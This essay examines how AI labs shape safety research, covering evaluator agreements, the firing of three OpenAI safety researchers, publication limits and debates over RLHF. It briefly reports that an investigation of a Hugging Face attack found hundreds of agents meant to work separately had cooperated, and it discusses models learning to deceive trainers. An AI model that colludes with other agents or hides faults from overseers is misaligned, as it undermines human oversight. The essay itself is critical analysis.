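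OpenAI set out its own principles that month. They included time to fix problems before assessors published them, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported. In November it named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability. The terms of METR's work at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI differ from each other and from those of the Hugging Face investigation:

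| | METR at OpenAI, August | METR at Anthropic, October | Apollo at OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Three people for six days | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Data that OpenAI supplied, some of it on request | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Nine researchers, at METR's request | Staff should share information outside a few excluded categories | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
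| What the lab may remove | Almost any non-public information | Narrowly defined details, but not findings on risks | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |

The rules on how staff can talk to outside evaluators may matter most. Anthropic employees should answer METR's questions unless the subject is off limits, such as customer data or model architecture. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, so that employee can't quietly report a problem to Apollo.

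Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, according to its terms as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning, and no document records it. Requiring confirmation protects the manager from a false accusation, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish testimony against the company.

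Several critics, including thezvi, thought OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise, though thezvi welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

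Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI acknowledged METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones isn't a neutral critic, because its parent company has sued OpenAI, but this point rests on OpenAI's own acknowledgement.

The term "independent evaluator" now covers very different arrangements. METR can publish its findings about Anthropic without permission, but SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. That makes its role closer to a consultant's. The lab chose the evaluator in each case, so labs could favour evaluators who ask easier questions without altering any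 reports.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI had told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He thought this implied he had leaked trade secrets, which he denied.

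OpenAI told CNBC that the three researchers had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI later claimed to have found a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no details.

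The Wall Street Journal traced the dismissals to a leak investigation. In September, the news site The Information had claimed that a new technique made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt on the app Signal to disappear. Greenblatt and the three researchers deny leaking confidential information. OpenAI said it hadn't approved Signal for such conversations, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

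Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

We can't tell from the public evidence who is right. A company that feared losing a valuable design would have reason to investigate anyone who might have leaked it, and disappearing messages would make it more suspicious even of innocent people. But OpenAI could say which rule each researcher broke without revealing the secret it was protecting. If it doesn't want to do that publicly, it could show the evidence to an outsider both sides trust.

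Whatever OpenAI's motive, if other employees can't tell which conversations their colleagues lost their jobs over, the cautious ones will avoid all such conversations. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. He may have heard mostly from people who sympathised with him, but evaluators could miss something important if they lose even a few well-placed sources.

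The three researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their letter's recommendations. Korbak and Balesni had also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. It didn't, and METR was one of the four assessors it named in November.

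### What lab researchers may say and publish

OpenAI restricted criticism even by people who had left. Until May 2024 it asked departing employees to promise not to disparage the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, in some cases worth millions of dollars. After Vox exposed the practice, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's earned shares and never would. It dropped the clause from its exit papers and released former employees from the promise unless the company had made the same promise to them. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised, according to *OpenAI تلغي اتفاقية مثيرة للجدل مع الموظفين* in the Egyptian newspaper Al-Wafd.

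Employees still had to keep the company's secrets. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI staff published an open letter about the lack of protection for whistleblowers, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some safety employees at large AI developers who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to their managers. METR is neither an authority nor a manager, so the law might give little help to someone in Korbak's position.

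Labs also review papers before researchers can publish them. According to the former employee who spoke to Transformer, OpenAI's review discouraged people from starting some projects at all. Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher, left OpenAI in October 2024 and gave the freedom to publish as one of his reasons. He had helped write OpenAI's publication policies and thought some limits were reasonable in industry, but they had become too much for him. Other researchers left for different reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in 2026 with a warning about pressure to set aside "what matters most", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*. He did not mention limits on publishing.

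In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and could hold back strategically important ones on generative AI for six months. Staff said the company was especially reluctant to release papers that would help competitors or that made its Gemini models look worse than others. A company can protect an invention without misleading anyone, but if it hides unfavourable comparisons, readers will think its models are better than they are.

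### How to recognise a self-serving restriction

Some secrecy is good for safety. Publishing instructions for getting a model to help with a biological weapon could get people killed, and details of a security flaw help criminals until somebody fixes it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives malicious use and commercial sensitivity as reasons not to publish everything. Trade secrets can matter for safety too, since a rival that learned a better training method could build dangerous models sooner.

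The difficult cases are those in which information is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to read, evaluators need to know about the design to judge whether anyone will be able to supervise the next model, but the design may also be among the lab's most valuable secrets. Anthropic doesn't let METR see model architecture. METR can still check whether a model's written reasoning matches what the model does, but it will have more trouble predicting what a design change would hide.

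Comparing how often a lab removes favourable and unfavourable passages can help show whether it is protecting its reputation as well as its methods. Suppose evaluators write 100 passages about training methods, 50 favourable to the lab and 50 unfavourable. If the lab removes 10 of the favourable passages and 12 of the unfavourable ones, a wish to protect its methods explains both numbers. If it removes 10 and 35, it is probably also protecting its reputation. The comparison is fair only if both groups contain similar information, because some unfavourable passages, such as a description of a security hole, are dangerous to publish as well as embarrassing.

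Only someone who has seen the full text can compare it with the public version. METR (2026) did something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the complete report, and METR assessed, among other things, the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them. Sato, commenting on METR's evaluation of GPT-5, listed what METR had left out of the public version, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that no redaction had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Such assurances are more credible than a lab's own, but because METR wants to keep its access, they would be more convincing if a government institute had read the same material and agreed.

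A restriction should also be no broader or longer than its purpose requires. OpenAI's limit of 30 extracts kept most of the agents' exact words from readers but let the investigators paraphrase, so it concealed less than a ban on the subject would have. Delaying publication while a lab repairs a fault is easy to defend if the delay ends on a fixed date, even if the lab hasn't finished. Instructions for making weapons are an exception, because they may stay dangerous indefinitely.

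Outsiders can't apply any of these tests to a paper they don't know exists. Labs could help by publishing how many safety papers they reviewed, delayed and blocked each year, and why, and by letting a trusted outsider read the blocked ones. For now, most of the evidence comes from people who left. The public accounts may exaggerate the problem, since people with the worst experiences may be the most likely to leave and talk about them, or understate it, since those who stayed have the most to lose by complaining.

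## Changes in what counts as safety research and how hard the problem seems

Besides blocking papers and withdrawing access, labs could change what researchers want to study by changing their beliefs about which work makes AI safer and how hard the problem is. Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, argued in detail in *What just happened?* (August 2026) that something like this had happened. His history shows that people who wanted AI to be safe helped build the products that started the commercial race. It is weaker evidence that labs changed the beliefs of researchers elsewhere, who may have adopted the labs' methods simply because the methods worked.

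### How safety arguments led to ChatGPT

According to Ngo, the alignment community planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities. Paul Christiano did the most to turn this plan into a programme of experiments. He argued that AGI might come from methods researchers already had, so they could start learning to align it without first understanding intelligence. By about 2018, researchers had made three similar proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Christiano suggested combining many models that each imitate a human, Geoffrey Irving suggested having models debate in front of a human judge, and Jan Leike suggested using models to help people judge other models' work.

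Ngo argues that their engineering soon had little to do with these proposals. They trained language models on people's judgements of the models' answers, and wanted better language models for this. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the scaling from GPT-1 to the much larger GPT-2 and GPT-3, and justified it partly as a way to help alignment research. Irving later recalled that when the models wouldn't obey instructions, the team decided to "just make the language models stronger". Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2.

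By 2021 John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the beginning, was working on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as an alignment project, because a model that can look things up might be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. ChatGPT then reused much of WebGPT's code, and someone who was on the team around that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's launch drew billions of dollars into AI.

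Similar things happened at DeepMind and Anthropic. Irving moved to DeepMind, convinced colleagues that they were behind on language models, and in 2020 helped start Gopher, the company's first large one. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind presented as an advance in alignment and that was important for its later Gemini models. In its first paper, Anthropic described training a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as tackling alignment "directly". Ngo objects that Anthropic had no assistant that needed fixing, so it was inventing the product in order to align it. But he credits Anthropic with not releasing Claude before ChatGPT.

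Ngo relies on his own memory, conversations with people involved, and two books about the companies. He had criticised Amodei for publishing a paper on how language models improve with scale, but withdrew the criticism after readers told him that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months. But a commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team said the post captured many of the dynamics correctly, and remembered telling colleagues at the time that the honesty argument for WebGPT was bad.

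Ngo complains that people who set out to favour alignment ended up mainly advancing capabilities, and that almost nobody in the community said so, though he doesn't claim to know that faster AI progress has been bad for the world. Most of his history therefore describes safety researchers influencing labs. It shows labs influencing safety research only if their success changed what outsiders accepted as safety research. Ngo thinks it did, because Christiano's accurate predictions about AI lent credibility to OpenAI, where Christiano worked, and Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by him from that time. This is plausible, but Ngo doesn't compare what outsiders believed before and after.

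### Christiano's defence of human feedback

The dispute centres on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the first model towards answers the second scores highly. This works well when a good answer is easier to recognise than to write. But it rewards answers that look good to people, so a model could learn to hide faults from them.

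In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He had always expected simple versions to run into difficulties with very capable systems, but he worked on them because he thought it would be very difficult to study harder problems without a basic solution to the easy ones. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in what might go wrong if it worked. More ambitious proposals such as debate also need a model to learn from expensive judgements, so they could build on the same technique.

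Christiano also denied that RLHF had sped up AI much. He wrote that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway. He thought that if people underestimated AI for longer, progress would be slower at first but more abrupt once they noticed their mistake. This is an argument about overhangs, which are stocks of unused resources, such as computing power or untapped abilities in existing models, that could make later progress sudden.

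Ngo objects that safety researchers used overhang arguments to justify speeding up inputs such as algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that something else would hold progress back. A commenter replies that he misread the argument, which is that starting earlier brings dangerous AI sooner but with less computing power available, so each further step could take longer. That would help if the slower steps came when researchers had dangerous systems to study. But this reply depends on computing power staying scarce, and excitement about ChatGPT helped persuade companies to buy much more of it.

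Oliver Habryka challenged Christiano's account of ChatGPT in the comments. He attributed most of its success to human feedback, and guessed that its effect on AI was like adding about $10 billion of investment. Christiano thought that figure implausible. He argued that if people credited every important event in AI with an effect of that size, the total would far exceed the real variation in investment.

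Effects that differ in direction partly cancel out. If 100 independent events each raise or lower investment by $10 billion, the standard deviation of their total is √100 × 10, or $100 billion, whereas the total would be $1,000 billion if they all raised it. The exchange under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* also uncovered a misunderstanding. Habryka was counting all AI spending in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was happy to accept that figure, and estimated that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later without the ChatGPT release.

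Habryka still thought the harm was larger, because the extra money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending does, and because ChatGPT might have made the race between companies much worse. Christiano guessed that his own work on human feedback and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Both men were making informed guesses, they held opposite views of the work, and neither had data that could settle the matter.

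Their disagreement about who else would have done the work is more useful for judging lab influence. Christiano expected that Schulman's team would have built ChatGPT using human feedback or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the method if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Habryka knew of only one other lab with its own system for training on human feedback, Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. If ten friends each say that the other nine will do a job anyway, each can be right that abstaining alone would change little, even though all ten together could have delayed the job. This is one reason Ngo distrusts arguments about marginal effects.

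### What the InstructGPT comparison shows

Ngo's main evidence that human feedback mattered commercially comes from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo thinks this undermines Christiano's claim that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good dialogue instead.

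The comparison supports Ngo only if the larger model had also learned from good examples. Ngo says in brackets that it had, but OpenAI describes it only as a GPT-3 model. A GPT-3 model without that training mostly continues whatever text it receives, so it could lose to a much smaller model that had learned to answer questions. The result would then show that raters valued instruction training more than a hundredfold increase in size, but not how much of the benefit came from human feedback and how much a lab could have got from examples alone.

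The raters may also have favoured InstructGPT because it was trained to suit the preferences of people like them. Beth Barnes of METR raised this with Ngo, who at first thought it made little difference. When a commenter pressed him, he accepted that it might shrink the hundredfold advantage considerably, but he still found it suspicious that Christiano hadn't mentioned the result in his defence. Even a fair comparison of this kind would measure what raters like, which is only loosely related to what customers will pay for and has no clear relation to how dangerous a model is.

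OpenAI released a better pair of models to compare. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, and some people would count both as RLHF because the older one also learned from human ratings.

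Habryka and Ngo also cite Sydney as an example of a chatbot without RLHF. Sydney was the Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023, and it became notorious for unhinged replies. Habryka, however, was relying on another forum member's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Human feedback clearly made chatbots better, and Christiano probably underestimated how much, but these comparisons don't show that ChatGPT would have failed without it.

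### How the safety label spread

In the comments on his post, Ngo describes how work can come to count as safety research through a chain of justifications. Christiano's early theory dealt with alignment directly. Human feedback was supposed to make it possible to test such theories, and larger language models were supposed to make human feedback more useful. By this reasoning, building a more powerful model counts as a contribution to alignment.

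Each link in the chain may be reasonable, but the whole chain is less likely to hold than any single link. If there are three independent links, each with an even chance of holding, the whole chain has a one in eight chance. People who give work at the end of that chain as much credit as direct work on alignment would then overvalue it by a factor of eight. Labs have an obvious reason to prefer work at the end of the chain, because it is closest to their products.

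The label "safety" also spread to problems with little connection to catastrophe. Anthropic's early papers on harmlessness were largely about biased or offensive answers. OpenAI worked to stop GPT-2 from writing pornography, and most of its alignment researchers saw guardrails like these as a step towards preventing more serious harm. Ngo suggests calling this work product safety or, less charitably, brand safety. He also considers some of it political censorship. Whether or not he is right about that, a company can spend more on "safety" in this sense without learning how to control a superhuman system.

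Ren and others found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were highly correlated with models' general capabilities, including benchmarks of how well a model satisfies human preferences. A lab would raise its scores on these benchmarks just by building a more capable model, so higher scores are poor evidence that its safety researchers achieved anything. The correlation doesn't make the benchmarks worthless, since a more capable model may also be safer in some respects. Ren and others recommended that researchers report each benchmark's correlation with general capabilities.

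Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight (supervising systems too capable for people to check unaided), agrees that alignment and capabilities can't be cleanly separated. In reply to *What just happened?*, he argued that progress on alignment will inevitably make products more valuable, so showing that safety work sped up AI isn't enough to condemn that work. He also thought that researchers who avoid any question that might advance capabilities will do worse science.

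Ngo doesn't want a stricter definition of alignment either. He wants researchers to investigate surprising behaviour and form hypotheses about it, rather than mainly asking whether a technique works. Marks thinks this approach makes it too easy to mistake an attractive theory for progress, and that practical uses are a good way to find out which insights are real. The debate over pragmatic interpretability involves the same disagreement. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that once researchers judge their tools by performance on practical tasks, they pursue the score instead of trying to understand the model.

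Marks's standard suits labs because they can use a tool that passes a practical test. But it is also an ordinary scientific precaution, and Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders show why a field needs it. The standard's convenience for labs therefore doesn't show that researchers hold it because of the labs' influence.

### Why convenient beliefs come easily

Ngo argues that weak arguments spread because uncertain questions leave room for comfortable answers. Nobody can observe what would have happened if a researcher had turned down a job at a lab. If she takes it, she gains pay, status and colleagues she likes, and she can find arguments that her work makes things better. She can do this without lying, just by scrutinizing the arguments for leaving more closely than the arguments for staying.

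He uses himself as an example, saying that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. Once there, he accepted Sam Altman's argument that faster progress on algorithms would reduce a dangerous overhang of computing power. He stopped believing Altman was sincere when he learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power. Looking back, he thinks he had been "flinching away" from the possibility that he could no longer trust Altman.

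Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, thinks incentives change people's beliefs as well as their arguments. In his comments on *What just happened?*, he describes an "epistemic distortion field" in which profitable actions come to seem harmless or even helpful. In his view, intelligence doesn't protect people from this, because more intelligent people find more sophisticated justifications.

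Kulveit's group had tried to do what Ngo recommends. At a retreat in early 2023, its members discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as letting them write down intermediate steps. They published nothing on this and worked on other things. Kulveit says they got almost no credit, and that the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money until 2026. He also says that people admire Daniel Kokotajlo for leaving OpenAI and warning the public, but would hardly have noticed an equally principled person who had never joined.

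John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thought Kulveit's description was accurate but missed the obvious point. Wentworth believes he could earn ten times as much in a capabilities job, but doesn't want one because he thinks it would make everyone more likely to die. He suspects that people who consider such a job without being moved by this risk are looking for an excuse. Kulveit replied that he knew perhaps tens of people who could resist money and status in this way without harming themselves. He thinks most people would find the sacrifice too hard to keep up, so changing the incentives would be better.

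Incentives differ between social circles. One commenter complained that people from labs get invited to speak while Scott Garrabrant, a theorist known for his work at MIRI, gets few invitations. Habryka answered that in his circle, having worked on capabilities at a lab badly hurts a person's reputation, and that Garrabrant is very well respected. A researcher with friends in that circle might find it convenient to believe that labs do harm.

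The same applies to Ngo. A commenter pointed out that his criticism of the community had won him approval and status. In another exchange, Ngo acknowledged that the money and prestige he took from OpenAI should make readers more sceptical of him, since he now recommends a path he didn't take. Everyone in the argument has some motive for their beliefs, so motives can't settle who is right.

### Is the fault deeper than incentives?

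Wei Dai, who criticised MIRI's plans when most of LessWrong supported them, thinks Ngo puts too much weight on outside pressure and that people are simply very bad at strategy and philosophy. His main example is MIRI's early plan to build a friendly AI itself, which relied on a small team and possibly a single philosopher. No AGI lab was paying MIRI's staff, but Wei Dai considers this plan as serious a strategic error as later ones. He argues that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, the money would have funded that attempt.

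Ngo questioned whether MIRI still had this plan in 2016, and argued that the plan was at least safe if it failed. MIRI meant to solve the theory first, so if the theory proved too hard, the world would be no worse off. This is a real difference from training ever larger models, but it doesn't show that the field reasoned well before the labs arrived.

Researchers can also follow each other without a lab's involvement. Another commenter thought that many junior researchers had wasted time on AI control because Redwood Research worked on it, without understanding Redwood's reasons. The commenter partly blamed training programmes and small grants, which push people to start experiments within days. If this is right, some of the field's conformity would remain even if every lab closed. But labs do affect what people conform to, because their staff are among the most prominent people to copy.

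Different diagnoses lead to different remedies. Ngo wants a small number of people to become financially, socially and emotionally independent of the field, and to say publicly what would change their minds. *Pragmatisation is the Way Forward* (2026), a published reply, argues that this would mean turning inwards just as governments become willing to act. It proposes splitting the safety field into intellectual, political and capital arms, with the intellectual arm in charge. The other two would bargain with governments and investors, using lessons from nuclear power, biotechnology and insurance.

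This has the advantage of not requiring everyone to be a hero. But the thinkers would depend on the other two arms for money and attention, and the reply doesn't explain how they would keep authority over the people who supply both. Wei Dai's diagnosis is also a problem for both remedies, since independent researchers who are bad at strategy would still choose bad strategies.

### Did the evidence change their minds?

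Some researchers may have moved towards the labs' methods because those methods kept working. Ngo himself says that events have supported Christiano's views that AGI could come from existing methods and that AI would improve more gradually than Eliezer Yudkowsky expected. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he hadn't expected Sparrow's simple training to work, and changed his mind when it did. A researcher who took up RLHF after seeing such results wasn't necessarily motivated by money.

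Industrial selection could also have shifted the field's average opinion without changing anyone's mind. Where individuals did change their minds, the two explanations make different predictions:

| | If convenience changed their minds | If evidence changed their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Who changed | Mostly people at labs or hoping to join one | Anyone who followed the results, including critics of labs |
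| When they changed | After a job, grant or friendship | After an informative experiment |
| What happened when an argument failed | They found a new argument for the same conclusion | They became less sure of the conclusion |
| What happened after they left a lab | Their views moved away from the lab's | Their views stayed much the same |

Some of the history fits the evidence explanation. A commenter showed Ngo that Yudkowsky, who had no stake in OpenAI, had praised its paper on using human feedback to summarise text. Yudkowsky liked that the researchers had expected the method to fail under too much optimisation pressure and had measured when it did. Ngo called this surprising and said it moved him towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet at the time. Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021 to work on theory, and two years later he still defended RLHF. This counts against the idea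 that his salary explained his belief, though he may have wanted to protect his reputation.

Other parts are better explained by convenience. Ngo's own views moved away from the labs' after he left OpenAI. Altman continued to favour faster progress while pursuing a chip plan that contradicted one of his arguments for it. Ngo adds that alignment researchers at all three labs built larger language models, which some defended as safer than reinforcement learning systems, and then trained those models with reinforcement learning. This last point is less damning than he suggests, because someone can consistently think that adding a little reinforcement learning to a language model is safer than training a system that way from the start.

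Some researchers may have changed their views because of evidence, and others because the new views were convenient. The evidence is strongest on whether the methods work on today's models, so convenience can influence views on that question less. It can have much more influence on views about how hard it will be to align far more capable models, because nobody can yet test that.

Christiano accepts that this question is crucial to his defence, because most of the benefits of his research aren't real if training on human judgements can't lead to a workable way of aligning powerful AI. He doesn't think the case against such training is strong enough, because existing arguments make it plausible that a model will learn to deceive its trainers despite simple countermeasures, but don't justify putting the chance at 90 percent rather than 50. Ngo thinks Leike often concentrates on the possibility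 that alignment is relatively easy. Ngo agrees that someone should, as long as the resulting work doesn't make things worse if alignment is hard.

The most convenient belief for a safety researcher at a lab is that alignment is hard enough to require her work but easy enough for her methods to succeed. If alignment were trivial, the lab wouldn't need a safety team, and if it were hopeless, she would have to ask why the lab should exist. The convenient belief may still be true, but current experiments can't settle it, so outsiders shouldn't count agreement among lab staff as many independent judgements.

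### Concern about AI and choice of research

None of this means that labs invented the fear of AI. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI risk, argued against that idea in October 2026, in response to cynics who say that companies warn of catastrophe to raise their share prices or to win rules that shut out competitors. He cited a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10 percent or higher. He also noted that Amodei was debating the danger in 2013, and that Altman wrote about it ten months before starting OpenAI.

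Labs have sometimes discouraged concern about existential risk. A commenter on *What just happened?* who worked in DeepMind's communications and policy organisation from 2018 recalled that it guided researchers to dismiss questions about this risk as science-fiction alarmism. The commenter said that staff lobbied for months before the company became less discouraging, and that the resistance came from middle layers of the organisation rather than its leaders. This is evidence against the claim that labs invented the fear to advertise their products, because a lab doing that would be unlikely to train its staff to play the fear down.

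However, the survey Alexander cites is weak evidence about who decides what the field studies, because equally worried people can favour very different research. In it, 72 percent of respondents said AI safety research should have higher priority, but that figure doesn't distinguish between kinds of research. A better test of labs' influence would be to ask researchers to divide a fixed budget between improving current training methods, mathematical theory and ways to enforce a halt, and then compare the answers of lab staff, people hoping to join a lab, and equally worried people with no such hopes.

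## What AGI lab influence does for safety

Most of the benefits people credit to labs' influence over safety research come from labs employing safety researchers or letting outsiders study their models. Labs can do both without changing what everyone else works on. A few benefits depend on labs influencing that wider research, and some critics doubt that even the labs' own safety work helps.

### Four ways labs can help

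Labs have the most capable models, and some of what those models do would be hard to discover elsewhere. Nobody outside OpenAI could have staged the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an experiment. OpenAI let investigators from METR and Redwood Research read its agents' messages and reasoning, which enabled them to show that hundreds of agents meant to work separately had cooperated. A university group testing one small public model at a time might never have thought to look for such cooperation.

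Labs can also pay for expensive experiments. Buying credits for a year at the rate those investigators used OpenAI's free credits would cost about $24 million, most of the money FAR.AI secured in 2025.

Research done at a lab can reach a product quickly. In late 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith went to Anthropic to help write the document describing how its Claude models should behave, a choice he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). An outsider with the same ideas could only publish them and hope that somebody at Anthropic used them. Carlsmith's job let him influence the product much more directly, though that doesn't prove Claude became safer.

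Staff who worry about safety can also change a lab's rules from inside. Holden Karnofsky's work on Anthropic's 2026 safety policy and its call for outside reviewers may be an example, though outsiders can't tell how much of this Anthropic would have done without him. Insiders don't always make the rules stricter. In February, Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in the same policy, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

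Access and free credits are valuable partly because labs keep their best models to themselves. If a government institute had equally good models and computers, researchers could get both benefits without a lab's permission.

### Ellen's case against safety work at labs

Remmelt Ellen argued in 2024 that a technical safety researcher at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic should expect to do harm on balance. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* gives four reasons:

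1. Safety researchers can't catch up, because engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the world.
2. Safety work helps capabilities. Alignment methods help companies sell models, and findings about dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them.
3. Competition changes the job. Managers can tell safety staff to work on products, and long hours among well-paid colleagues cloud people's judgement.
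4. Safety teams make labs look responsible, which helps them recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers. Ellen calls this safety-washing.

If safety researchers can't catch up, their work is useless, but that alone doesn't make it harmful. It does harm only if it speeds up dangerous AI or weakens efforts to restrain it, so Ellen's conclusion depends on the other three reasons.

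The best evidence that safety methods help companies sell models is that human feedback helped make ChatGPT a success. The evidence on dangerous ideas is weaker. One commenter doubted that a few safety researchers could matter much, because several people are usually close to any discovery. Ellen replied that someone who specialises in dangerous capabilities could well find a mechanism that others had missed.

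There is at least one example of safety research helping capabilities in this way. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) cites researchers who found a way for models to handle longer texts and wrote that this "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability. Guest and colleagues still expect such accidents to have a small effect, because so many people are already trying to build more capable AI. Findings published by outsiders can also inspire capabilities researchers, so the risk is a better argument for publishing carefully than for avoiding labs.

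The strongest reply to Ellen came from a commenter who argued that whoever took the job instead would be less skilled and less worried about safety, and that the lab would go on advertising its safety work anyway. Colleagues' beliefs tend to converge, so the lab would also lose someone who might have persuaded the others to be careful. The commenter thought even capabilities jobs were probably worth taking, because engineers see more of what a lab is building and colleagues can't dismiss their concerns as something they are paid to raise.

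Ellen replied that this treats a collective decision as an individual one. If career advisers stopped recommending lab jobs and explained why, a whole community might start to oppose the labs' work. He would rather see labs hire less talented, "sketchy-looking" people. A mass refusal could damage a lab's reputation, while one person's refusal mostly changes who holds the job. But if only safety-minded people refused, the labs would be left with the people who were least worried.

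80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, disagreed with Ellen. A staff member wrote that for some readers a job at a lab, even outside safety, could be the best next step. Ellen objected that the non-profit's job board called such jobs "handpicked" and let people apply without reading its warnings about them. Both had a stake in the dispute, because 80,000 Hours had recommended these jobs for years and Ellen was urging lab staff to help him restrict the companies.

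They also disagreed about how much to expect from whistleblowers. The commenter who favoured lab jobs said nobody had blown the whistle because the models weren't dangerous yet, and expected people to risk their careers once the models became dangerous. Ellen thought that by then the labs would be too rich and powerful to restrain. He wanted staff to expose current wrongdoing, such as illegally collected training data, so that outsiders could use the evidence in lawsuits.

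Safety-washing is the hardest of Ellen's reasons to assess, because a safety team can reassure politicians who might otherwise have acted, but it can also alarm them. OpenAI's decision to let METR and Redwood investigate led to a report that frightened the public, a result a company wouldn't want from marketing.

### How a safer model can do more harm

Guest and colleagues describe a more specific way alignment work could backfire, which they call the dangerous valley. A company may refuse to release a very unsafe model because an accident would ruin the company. If researchers make the model somewhat safer, the company may decide the release is worth the risk, even though other people would bear most of the damage.

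Suppose that releasing a model is worth *B* to the company, that there is a chance *p* of a disaster costing *D*, and that the company pays a share *s* of that cost. The company expects to gain from the release when

*B > s p D*.

Society gains only when *B > pD*, if nobody else benefits. With *B* at $10 billion, *D* at $100 billion and *s* at one-fifth, the results are:

| Chance of disaster | Company's expected gain from release | Society's expected gain from release | Does the company release it? |
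|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −$2 billion | −$50 billion | No |
| 30% | $4 billion | −$20 billion | Yes |
| 5% | $9 billion | $5 billion | Yes |

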